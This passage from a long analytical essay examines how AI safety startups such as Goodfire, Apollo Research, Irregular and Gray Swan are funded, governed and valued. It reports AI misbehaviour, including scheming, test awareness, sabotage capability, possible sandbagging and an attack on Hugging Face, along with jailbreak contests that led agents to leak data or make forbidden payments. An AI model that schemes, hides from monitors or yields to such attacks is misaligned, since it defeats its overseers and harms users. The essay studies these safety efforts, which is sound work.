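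The price is a poor measure of how much customers spend on interpretability. At ten times revenue, Goodfire would need 100 customers each paying $5 million a year to justify $5 billion through sales alone. A buyer such as OpenAI doesn't need those customers, because it would get researchers who are hard to hire and tools it could use immediately on its own models, and would keep both from its competitors. For a developer valued at $965 billion, as Anthropic is, the purchase would pay for itself if it raised the developer's value by about half a percent.

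A safety company with a small market might therefore still sell for enough to return a fund, if one very large developer needs what it has. But only a few developers could pay $5 billion, and some of them have their own interpretability teams. An investor counting on such a sale is betting that at least one of them will want to buy when the company is ready to sell. OpenAI's interest also followed a series of breaches, and might have been much weaker without them.

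Goodfire still ended up working with OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of the outside assessors. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### Whether the wider market served the safety aim

Goodfire now puts less emphasis on extreme risks when it describes itself. An earlier version of its *About Us* page gave its goal as "enabling a safe transition into a post-AGI world." In the 2026 version on its website, the goal is AI that people can understand, debug and shape "like software." Goodfire mentioned catastrophic risks in its seed announcement but not in its two later funding announcements. This is weak evidence of a change in priorities, since companies write such pages for customers and recruits. Goodfire also promised scientific progress on the earlier page, and it still calls alignment "nonnegotiable"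 in its Series B announcement.

There is little sign that investors forced Goodfire into a wider market. Ho wanted a venture-backed business before the company existed, and the post already described a plan to start with customers' immediate problems and address long-term risks later. Goodfire had raised only $7 million when it began working with the Arc Institute. Investors may have encouraged the expansion, and the founders may have expected them to like it, but the public record mostly suggests that investors chose founders who already wanted a large company.

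The work in biology can help safety research in a limited way. There is no agreed list of the concepts a language model should contain, so it is hard to know whether a feature's label is correct. Biologists have mapped parts of the genome in detail, so interpretability researchers can check their methods against those maps. But training a DNA model doesn't reward it for hiding information from researchers, so a method that works on Evo 2 might still fail on a language model that has learned to recognize tests.

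Goodfire still works on such problems. In June 2026 it published research on monitoring evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and its study of Olmo dealt with harmful requests. OpenAI was interested in buying the company for help with misbehaving AI systems, at one of the highest prices anyone has considered paying for a safety startup. That is some evidence for Ho's view that the business and the mission can support each other.

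Goodfire also compares well with other funding, at least in the amount of money. If only a fifth of its $207 million goes to work on risks from advanced AI, that is about $41 million, roughly four times the total Conjecture is known to have raised. The drawbacks are harder to estimate. Some of Goodfire's researchers might otherwise have worked on safety full time at a nonprofit or an AI developer, and the company's tools also make AI more capable and easier to sell. Ho accepted the second drawback in 2023, writing that it is hard to advance safety without also advancing capabilities.

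Goodfire does not appear to have published how its researchers divide their time between frontier safety, ordinary model improvement and biology. The Apollo reader warned about this division, which can shift considerably without any change in the product or the mission statement. Scientific customers might fund safety research that nobody else would, or their work might gradually leave the researchers less time for it. Goodfire's first $207 million came from investors, so the choice of how to divide researchers' time will become harder to avoid when the company has to rely on revenue from customers.

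## Apollo Research: a nonprofit evaluator that took venture money

Apollo Research, in London, began in 2023 as a grant-funded nonprofit project. It tests AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It also raised a seed round to build a product.

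### From grants to a company

Apollo Research introduced itself in 2023 as a team of eight, including Lee Sharkey, who had led the sparse autoencoder work at Conjecture. It operated legally under its fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit Rethink Priorities. Apollo estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year and could use another $7 million to $10 million. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023), from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists a grant of about $1.5 million that June, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* lists a later grant of $2.2 million.

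The founders were already considering a PBC in 2023, but as a second choice. They would have preferred philanthropy or governments to pay for everything, because trying to maximize profits from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives." For example, an auditor that wants repeat customers has a reason to give them favorable results. The founders said their decision would depend on how much donors gave and on whether they could find a product that made money and improved safety.

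By 2026, Apollo Research had come to see a company as a better option than a nonprofit. In *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, Apollo Research (2026) reported that demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It also predicted that frontier AI safety would become a large market. It did not mention a shortage of donations, and philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research.

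Apollo had considered this change long before the seed investors owned any shares, so the investors can't have forced it by vote or veto. The founders may still have adjusted their plans to what investors would fund. In 2023 they listed auditing, red-teaming and interpretability tools as possible businesses, but the product they chose was a monitor for AI agents. AI agents have become far more common since then, which would be a good reason to change the plan with or without investors.

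The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Without that payment, shareholders would have received for free what donors had paid for. Apollo has not published the price. The nonprofit's staff and its relationships with AI developers, which a valuation of intellectual property doesn't normally cover, may have been worth more. Apollo says the nonprofit's remaining money will go toward its original mission, for example by supporting the wider field of evaluations.

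The venture firm 50Y led the seed round. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, the Safe AI Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The round was oversubscribed, so Apollo could presumably choose among investors. Apollo disclosed neither the amount nor the valuation, so outsiders can't calculate how large an exit these investors need.

### A monitor for coding agents

Apollo set up a separate product team to build Watcher, which supervises coding agents, AI systems that write software, run commands and change files with little human help. *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced the product and a partnership with Tailscale, whose software can collect records of what a company's agents do. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher checks each action against the user's request and blocks risky ones with an explanation. It also reviews whole sessions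 afterward. It looks for ordinary security problems, such as leaked passwords, as well as deception and attempts to escape oversight.

The company has grown since the conversion. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo Update May 2026* that it had three people in a new San Francisco office, with a goal of more than ten by the end of the year, and planned to open an office in Washington. It later announced in *Watcher is now self-serve* that anyone could use Watcher for free, though teams that want to run it on their own machines must arrange this with the company. In a more recent hiring post, Apollo wrote that Watcher was "deployed across many organizations." It has not named paying customers or published revenue.

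On the earlier assumptions, Apollo would need about $100 million in yearly sales to interest even a $100 million venture fund. If it charged $20 a month per developer for Watcher, it would need about 417,000 paying developers to reach that. Evaluations alone would be even less likely to reach $100 million, since a dozen AI developers paying $2 million a year each would bring in only $24 million.

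Apollo has continued its safety research, and its *A Science of Scheming* lists work as recent as December 3, 2026. In September its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told a Senate subcommittee that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse (Hobbhahn, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, 2026). In November Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI assessing its models (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

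Evaluations are now the scheming team's second priority, after basic research on how training might produce scheming in future models. A company chasing revenue would probably put evaluations first, since AI developers pay for them and the basic research has no obvious buyer.

Apollo's change in wording is a weak sign of movement in the other direction. In January it said it was building "AGI safety products," but *About Apollo* describes Watcher as "an AI security tool." Companies already have budgets for security, so the new label may only be better marketing. The change would matter more if Apollo started choosing features to suit security buyers at the expense of work on scheming.

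### Hobbhahn's case and its condition

Hobbhahn (2026) defended the new direction in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post published alongside the announcement. He defines AGI safety products as tools that meaningfully increase safety and make a profit. By AGI he means AI that can automate safety research, for instance by running a project that would take an expert six months or longer. His examples of such products include monitoring, interpretability and automated red-teaming, and he names Goodfire as one company that fits.

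Hobbhahn thinks such products are a good idea "if and only if" the incentive to sell them also leads to greater safety. Otherwise customers will pull the company toward less useful work. The two incentives match only if what a company learns from its product also applies to the future systems that worry him most.

Hobbhahn expects it to carry over for two reasons. First, the earliest AI systems that can automate research will probably resemble today's models, so a good monitor for current agents should be adaptable to later ones. Second, some ordinary problems resemble the dangerous ones. Access controls that stop a dishonest employee from stealing data can also restrain a misaligned model, and a well-calibrated monitoring system can be adapted to different kinds of failure. He concedes that anyone who thinks safety mainly requires new theory should reject his argument.

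How much the product work must contribute to safety depends on how much safety research is given up for it. If a nonprofit with 20 safety researchers becomes a company with 15 researchers and 40 product staff, the average product employee must contribute at least an eighth as much to safety as a researcher to make up for the five lost. If 20 of the product staff would otherwise have done safety research elsewhere, the field has lost 25 researchers, and the required share rises to five eighths. A company that keeps all its researchers and hires its product staff from outside the field contributes more to safety even if the product work helps only a little, as long as the product does no harm. Apollo tells applicants that they don't need a background in AI safety, which helps its case because it can hire people who wouldn't otherwise have done safety research.

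Customers may also be bad at noticing whether a monitor catches scheming. Suppose a company's agents make 100 harmful mistakes in a month and deliberately deceive someone once. A monitor that catches 90 of the mistakes but misses the deception has caught 89% of the failures, and one that also catches the deception has caught 90%. No customer would notice the difference, and a successful deception may never be counted. But customers will notice false alarms and delays. Apollo cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypass their employer's security policies for AI code.

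Market feedback will therefore mostly help Watcher catch common failures. Apollo needs another source of feedback on rare ones, and its research team can provide some. In 2026, the team ran pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI in which it red-teamed the monitoring systems those companies had built for their own coding agents. Such tests can include deceptive behavior that customers would seldom encounter or recognize.

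Hobbhahn also notes that computer security makes up about 5% to 10% of spending on information technology, and thinks AI safety could become a similarly large market. Eric Ho made a similar guess before founding Goodfire. Both guesses have the same weakness, since much of the spending on AI safety could go to products that do little about extreme risks. Hobbhahn also expects that an organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo came to about $3.7 million. Donors could pay for the computing, but he thinks venture investors move faster.

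He compares AI safety to solar power, which first needed scientific discoveries and then large-scale manufacturing, a job better suited to companies. The comparison reasonably describes how technology spreads, but it is a weak argument for venture capital. Although solar panels became cheap, venture investors lost most of the money they put into startups developing new energy materials.

He also argues that companies interested only in profit would take years to enter this market and would build worse tools. Investors have moved faster than that. Raindrop raised $35 million to monitor agents less than eight months after Apollo's announcement (Metinko, 2026, *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents*). Wheatley (2026) reported in November, in *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*, that another startup, Pretxt, had raised $5 million for real-time oversight of agents.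 Agent monitoring would probably have attracted money without Apollo, but it is less clear that it would have attracted people who care whether a monitor can catch a model trying to deceive it. Hobbhahn's argument now depends mainly on whether it would have attracted those people.

### Objections from readers

One reader thought Hobbhahn had the order wrong. The reader argued that successful startups often change direction before they find something customers want, so a founder should build whatever sells, then build the safety product a year later with more money and staff. This is sensible advice for keeping a company alive, but by then the company will have hired people to sell the first product, and its investors will expect that product to keep growing. Conjecture hoped to pay for research with product profits, but its first product never made much progress.

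Another reader, who was considering building safety monitors, worried that they might really be "things that make AI more reliable for using in a commercial context." If businesses hold back from using AI because it is unreliable, a good monitor would make them more willing to use it, which makes AI development more profitable. The reader suggested asking whether an AI company's capabilities team, caring only about money, could have built the same thing. Such a team could seemingly build basic monitoring, since Anthropic and OpenAI have built monitors for their own agents. But Apollo found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system, so an outside group with different priorities can still add something.

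Someone replying from Apollo's side accepted that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful, but argued that the harm would be small because hundreds of people at AI companies already work full time on advancing the most capable models. The reader answered that those people are not all working on monitors.

The reply is convincing for a company of Apollo's size, but less so if Apollo becomes one of the billion-dollar safety companies Hobbhahn hopes will emerge. A monitor used across the economy would greatly affect how much businesses use AI. Whether that is bad depends on how much of the added use would have been dangerous without the monitor.

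The same reader saw a possible benefit in a widely used monitor, which could find real examples of misaligned behavior that researchers badly need. But many of those examples would involve customers' private code. Watcher's free version sends sessions to Apollo's servers for grading, while organizations that host Watcher themselves can keep their records private. Organizations with the most sensitive work, where a scheming agent could do the most damage, are probably the most likely to keep their records from Apollo.

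Hobbhahn seems more worried about his own judgment than most of his readers were. He describes companies "getting pulled sideways," for example from safety evaluations to tests of what models can do, which AI developers also want and which earn more. A company might also find too few AI developers to support it and start selling to other businesses, with no clear reason to think the new work helps with advanced AI. Founders can plausibly defend each step, for example by saying it will fund more safety work later, but he doubts they can reliably tell when that is true. Apollo is already in the position he warned about, because it sells beyond AI developers by offering Watcher to anyone who uses coding agents, though it announced that plan at the start and gave its reasons, so the move isn't evidence of drift.

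### PBC duties and mission seats

Delaware, where most US startups incorporate, also requires a PBC's directors to weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. Courts rarely overrule a balance that directors reached with care and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adds that the people affected can't sue if directors neglect their interests. Only shareholders can, and they have little reason to sue over a profitable decision. The law therefore protects directors who put safety first but does little to make others do so.

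An ordinary corporation gives its directors most of the freedom that a PBC does, since they can usually defend spending on safety as good for the company in the long run. One of Hobbhahn's readers made this point and asked why Apollo had become a PBC, which might put off investors. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, replied that no investor had cared when Fulcrum raised its seed round. So being a PBC seems to deter few investors at that stage, but it probably adds little to directors' freedom.

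Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. If the board grows to six members, the sixth seat will also go to a mission director. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of how advanced AI might develop.

The other directors can always outvote Apollo's mission directors. On a three-seat board, Kokotajlo has one vote in three. If the board grows to five, the mission director will have one vote in five, and at six seats the two mission directors will have a third of the votes. By contrast, a trust can choose three of Anthropic's five directors. Apollo has not said who appoints or removes its mission directors, or whether they can veto anything. It says it is still working on further safeguards.

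A director without a majority can still be useful. Kokotajlo will see plans before the public does and can insist that the board discuss them. The board has three directors, so he needs to persuade only one colleague to form a majority. He could also resign in protest, and a public resignation would damage a company whose reputation depends on its independence.

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that such directors achieve much even when they control the board. Weiss studied the structures that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted to put the public interest ahead of profit. One problem is that whoever supplies the money, computing power or knowledge that a startup needs can pressure its directors, even without formal votes. Outside directors who sincerely care about safety may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

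Suppose Apollo had six months of cash left and a customer offered a large contract for capability tests. A mission director could object, but would have no money to offer instead. Apollo's remaining philanthropic donors could fund some of the research while the product struggled. They could not fund the product team for long, though, and that team will probably account for most of the new spending.

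Weiss also thinks outside directors may know too little about the business to recognize a safety problem. A company can neglect safety because its managers have other priorities or because they fail to see the danger, and an independent director helps only in the first case. This is less of a concern at Apollo than at many companies, since Kokotajlo knows the subject well. But many of the important choices will be technical and gradual, such as which failures Watcher should detect first, and the product team will always know more about those than the board.

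The Harvard Law Review chapter borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe public companies abandoning social aims under pressure from the stock market. The chapter argues that the stronger pressure at AI startups comes from "superstakeholders," meaning indispensable employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits.

Its main example is OpenAI, where the nonprofit board had full legal control but could not use it. When the board removed Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and he was back within days. The employees had a lot to lose, since a share sale a few months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. But many of them may simply have trusted Altman, and the chapter describes its account as partly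 speculative.

Apollo could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it pays its staff partly in shares, as most startups do, both the product team and the safety researchers will gain from a large exit. Employees who joined to reduce risk might resist a bad decision more strongly than any mission director could, but they might also find it easy to defend a decision that makes them rich. Resistance will probably weaken as the company hires more people who came for the product.

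Apollo's rule on partners is stricter than OpenAI's was. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo accepts no investment from organizations whose models it tests or expects to test, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in an organization out of that organization's evaluation. These rules should prevent an AI developer from gaining the position that Microsoft had. But Apollo still needs those developers to give it access to their models, and they can withdraw that access whether or not they own shares in Apollo.

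These rules date from before the conversion and cover money from the organizations Apollo evaluates. Apollo now has its own product, Watcher, which overlaps with the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI supply with their agents. When Apollo reports a weakness in one of those monitors, it also gives customers a reason to use Watcher. There is no evidence that this has affected its findings, and it has worked with OpenAI to fix what it found. A rule separating the people who test rival monitors from those who sell Watcher would still be worth having, though it would be awkward for a company that wants its research and product teams to learn from each other.

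### What safety-minded funds change

Two investors in Apollo's seed round, Juniper Ventures and the Safe AI Fund, are venture funds that look for companies working on safety. Geoff Ralston, who founded the Safe AI Fund, was president of the startup investor Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety creates the trust people need before they will use a technology. For example, passengers board airplanes without worrying because decades of work have made flying safe. Cybersecurity has become a $300 billion industry, and Ralston thinks it makes online business possible rather than slowing it down.

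The fund's other investments include Lucid Computing, which verifies where AI computations run; the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents; and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses. All three sell protection to customers who benefit from it directly, so they avoid much of the problem cleantech companies had. Ralston thinks safety companies have to become profitable because philanthropy and regulation alone can't pay for enough safety.

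But Ralston also lists existential threats from misaligned systems, the risk Apollo was founded to reduce, among the dangers that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to fix. Ralston and Hobbhahn can both be right if Watcher pays for itself by catching ordinary failures and donors keep funding the research on scheming. But investors would then mostly be paying for the part of the company that the market might have supplied anyway.

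Ralston writes that investors who back safety startups are "chasing returns." If so, his fund depends on a few large exits, as other venture funds do, but they can be far smaller than the exits a large fund needs. Suppose a $30 million fund, ignoring fees, owns 5% of each of its companies at exit and has three successes. To triple its money, it needs those three exits to average $600 million. To return only what its limited partners put in, it needs an average of $200 million. Ralston's article doesn't say what return his limited partners expect. That figure would be better evidence of the pressure on founders than the fund's name is.

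A fund that invests only in safety also has less protection from bad luck. The 20 companies following the broad plan in the earlier example had a 64% chance of at least one success because their outcomes were independent. If all 20 depended on the same event, such as a law requiring AI monitoring, the chance would be 5%. Safety startups are somewhere between these two cases. A specialized fund may therefore need its few successes to be larger, or prefer companies that can also sell to ordinary businesses.

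These funds probably have the most influence at the beginning. They can back founders whom other investors would turn down, and they may be more patient when a founder refuses profitable work that doesn't help the mission. Their influence shrinks as the company grows, because later rounds dilute their stakes and a small fund can't lead a $50 million round. Apollo would have to raise that much from larger firms, which need larger exits.

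Safety-minded investors could also use different contracts. The Harvard Law Review chapter discusses a proposal for cheap loans that turn into shares if founders abandon their mission. The prospect of dilution would give existing owners a reason to resist drift. The chapter describes a shortage of investors willing to buy such loans, and Hobbhahn's warning about motivated reasoning suggests that it would be hard to agree on when a company had abandoned its mission.

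Hobbhahn suggests that funders could pay researchers to spend six months finding out whether their work could become a product before choosing a legal form. If it could, the money would become an investment in a PBC, and if not, a donation to a nonprofit. He mentions several programs that come close, including one run by 50Y. A venture fund would have to record every donation as a total loss, so the plan would suit a foundation better, or a fund whose limited partners had agreed to it in advance.

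## Irregular and Gray Swan: testing firms that depend on expert labor

Apollo can sell the same monitoring software to thousands of companies, but each of its evaluations takes a few specialists' time, and much of the work is new each time. Irregular and Gray Swan, two startups that attack AI models to find their weaknesses, face the same limit, so both are trying to turn some of their experts' work into software.

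### Why expert testing resembles consulting

A consulting firm sells its employees' time, so it has to hire almost twice as many people to double its sales. A firm that tests AI models is in much the same position. Few people understand both language models and a field such as hacking or virology well enough to do the work, and AI developers want to hire them too.

Much of the work is also specific to one model. As OpenAI explains, an AI agent's results depend partly on its "harness," the setup that determines which tools it can use, how it tracks information and how it recovers from mistakes. A tester who reuses last year's harness may underestimate a new model.

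Test results go out of date with the next model release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, lists nine evaluations for 2025 in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, six of them in partnership with a developer. The tests also go out of date. Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did better than people had on Apollo's sabotage tests and nearly reached the maximum score. Apollo needs harder tests because these could no longer measure the full extent of the model's ability to commit sabotage.

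Contracts can make it hard for testing firms to reuse their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One treats whatever the tester produces as OpenAI's confidential information. The tester may use it for research and publish it with OpenAI's written approval, but may not use it commercially. A firm that designs a good test under such a contract may therefore be unable to sell it to the next customer. The excerpts are only illustrations, and a firm in high demand could probably negotiate better terms or rely on tools it already owned. Founders who hope to turn consulting work into a product still have reason to check for such a clause before signing.

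The number of customers is small too. By December 2024 Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting with Amazon and Microsoft, which together made up most of the market at the time. Yet Apollo Research (2024) reported that it was looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and that its leaders spent a lot of their time raising money. The evaluations may not have lost money themselves, but they clearly didn't earn enough to pay for the research and policy work Apollo did that no developer had ordered.

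### Six people inside OpenAI

Outside testers have usually had little time with a model before its release. In 2026, Apollo Research tested a nearly finished version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the problem arose long before there was a final version to test.

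In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16 OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as its first embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company.

Apollo Research has the largest part for which staffing is public. It wants six people to spend four months finding out whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it.

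Six people working for four months do two person-years of work. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the project costs $600,000, and a firm that wanted a 40% gross margin would have to charge $1 million. To reach $20 million in yearly revenue, the firm would need 20 such projects and 40 researchers with no idle time between projects. To reach $100 million, the least that would interest a $100 million fund on the earlier assumptions, it would need 100 projects and 200 researchers. If its customers were a dozen AI developers, each would have to buy an average of more than eight projects a year.

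A commercial firm would also be competing with organizations that don't charge AI companies for their work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing, equipment and desks. METR relies on donors and accepts access and free model use for its risk assessments, but no payment. Since 2025, OpenAI's general policy has been to offer all outside assessors money or free use of its models, and never to make payment depend on the result. OpenAI is evidently willing to pay, but a startup may find it hard to charge $1 million for something a respected nonprofit does for free.

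The assessors have more freedom to publish than earlier testers had, with some large exceptions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its pilot. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavorable. If Apollo learns something by talking to an employee, it must verify it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

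Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for all four assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Cool-off periods are usually meant to stop people from judging a company and then immediately going to work for it. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

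Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

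By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the assessment's scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers fear Apollo won't be able to reach a definite conclusion. Whoever is right, the dispute shows a commercial risk of this work, because Apollo has committed six scarce people for four months while its client still decides what they may examine.

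Embedded work could become steadier if developers adopted GovAI's recommendations. Its paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter, in three areas: monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. If a dozen developers each hosted a team of six for each area, they would need 216 assessors. At the price above, or $500,000 a year per assessor, the market would be worth $108 million a year. This could support several good small firms, but a venture-backed firm that needed $100 million in sales would have to win nearly all of it.

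### What $20 million of revenue is worth

Software companies often have gross margins of 70% to 80%, because serving another customer costs them little. Consulting firms more often have margins of 30% to 40%. The table compares a software firm, priced at ten times revenue as before, with a services firm that has the same sales, shown at two possible prices. These are round numbers, and actual prices vary widely with growth and the market.

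| | Software firm | Services firm, priced on gross profit | Services firm, priced like a consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Gross margin | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Yearly gross profit | $16 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Price as a multiple of revenue | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Value of the company | $200 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| Value of a 10% stake | $20 million | $10 million | $4 million |

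In the middle column, the buyer pays 12.5 times gross profit for both companies, so the lower margin by itself halves the value. Buyers may pay even less because they doubt that a services firm can grow as quickly. This firm would have to find another 40 researchers to double its sales. Its most valuable employees could also leave soon after the acquisition.

The last row matters most to a venture fund. If a $100 million fund owns 10% of the company, the software firm returns 20% of the fund and the consultancy returns 4%. The consultancy's founders might still do very well. If they had never raised money and owned all the shares, they would receive $40 million between them, about as much as if they owned a fifth of the software firm.

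### Irregular's $450 million valuation

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. The Israeli company tests how useful an AI model would be to an attacker and how well it resists attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

In September 2025 Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million from Sequoia Capital, Redpoint Ventures, Swish Ventures and individuals including Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the security company Wiz. The money came in two rounds a few weeks apart. Sequoia invested $30 million in the first, according to CTech, and joined other investors in the second, which raised about $50 million. A source close to the deal put the valuation at $450 million (Brandom, 2025, *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*).

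Irregular described its yearly revenue only as "millions." If it was $9 million, the company's $450 million valuation was 50 times revenue, far above any multiple in the table, so investors can't have been valuing it as a consultancy. To reach that valuation at five times revenue, Irregular would need $90 million in yearly sales, or 90 projects the size of Apollo's at OpenAI.

The investors presumably want Irregular to be worth much more than $450 million. Early-stage investors in the survey by Gompers and colleagues aimed for 7.5 times their money on average. If later rounds halve their stake, Irregular would have to be worth about $6.8 billion to meet that target. At ten times revenue, it would need $675 million in yearly sales, more than six times the estimate above for embedded assessments at every major developer. Irregular therefore has to find other customers or sell something that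 costs far more than a test.

Irregular's plans are consistent with that. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) reports that the money is for defensive systems, testing infrastructure and security tools. Lahav told Brandom that much economic activity will soon involve people dealing with AI systems and AI systems dealing with each other, and that this will break existing security in many places. If he is right, any business that uses AI agents could become a customer.

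Irregular also builds simulated environments in which AI models play both attacker and defender, according to Founders' Daily Briefing's *Irregular raises $80M*. Such an environment could make testing cheaper because the company can reuse it on each new model. Suppose a simulated corporate network costs $2 million to build and $50,000 to run on each new model, while each manual test costs $500,000. The simulation becomes cheaper overall with the fifth model, and after ten models it has cost $2.5 million instead of $5 million. But if new models outgrow it after three releases, Irregular has spent $2.15 million on work that would have cost $1.5 million by hand.

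So the saving depends on how long an environment stays difficult and on how many developers let Irregular test their models in it. AI could keep an environment difficult for longer, because a more capable model playing the defender would make the same network harder to break into.

Another weakness of simulations is that a model may suspect it is being tested. Apollo found that Gemini 4 Argon often mentioned that it might be in a test, and once addressed the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought." This made Apollo less confident in the model's good behavior. Such suspicion is a serious problem for tests of what a model would choose to do. It is less serious for Irregular's tests of hacking ability, because a model that breaks into a realistic simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the network was real, although a model that fails may have been holding back.

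Irregular has a good reputation. Sequoia Capital, its lead investor, notes in *Partnering with Irregular* that OpenAI has cited Irregular's evaluations in the safety documents for several models, and that Anthropic and the UK government use SOLVE, Irregular's framework for assessing a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. A widely used framework can bring in customers even if it earns nothing directly. But neither the citations nor the framework shows that ordinary businesses will buy Irregular's security tools.

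### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its founders include Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou, who, with several colleagues, published an automated attack on language models in 2023. Their program searched for strings of odd-looking text that made a model comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on models the program had never been run against, which suggested that software could do part of a red-teamer's job.

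The company also pays outsiders to do this work by offering prizes to anyone who can break an AI system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. The prizes totaled roughly $170,000, or less than $3 per successful attack.

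A consulting firm would have to charge far more than that. If its researchers cost $300,000 a year, $170,000 would cover less than seven months of one researcher's work. The contest is cheap partly because most participants earn little or nothing for their time. Many of the 60,000 successes are probably variations on the same few tricks, so the number of distinct weaknesses is much smaller.

The attacks remain useful after the contest. Zou and colleagues turned the best ones into a benchmark and found that nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably safer. A company can use a collection of attacks to improve products for many customers. Gray Swan sells Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's AI system, and Cygnal, which screens the messages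 going into and out of the system. The contests supply new examples for both products, so an expense that would lower a consulting firm's margin can work more like research spending at a software company.

The findings also help Gray Swan sell its filters, because if almost every agent fails quickly, almost every business that uses one has a reason to buy protection. The results appear sound, and the UK government's AI Security Institute supported the contest, but customers have reason to keep Gray Swan's financial interest in mind.

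Contest organizers can ask thousands of strangers to make an agent reveal a password, because a computer can check whether they succeeded. But the first of Apollo's questions, whether training rewards subversion, needs a few people whom the developer trusts, because they have to see OpenAI's training records.

So few people have this expertise that their roles overlap. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. A founder of one testing company has therefore had a senior role in overseeing a major customer of the whole field, though there is no evidence that this has affected any test.

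### Buyers who want the experts

Some buyers will pay a high price for a firm because of its experts. In January 2026 the consulting company Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments and has also worked on AI safety. Accenture didn't disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion, or around $2.5 million for each of Faculty's about 400 employees.

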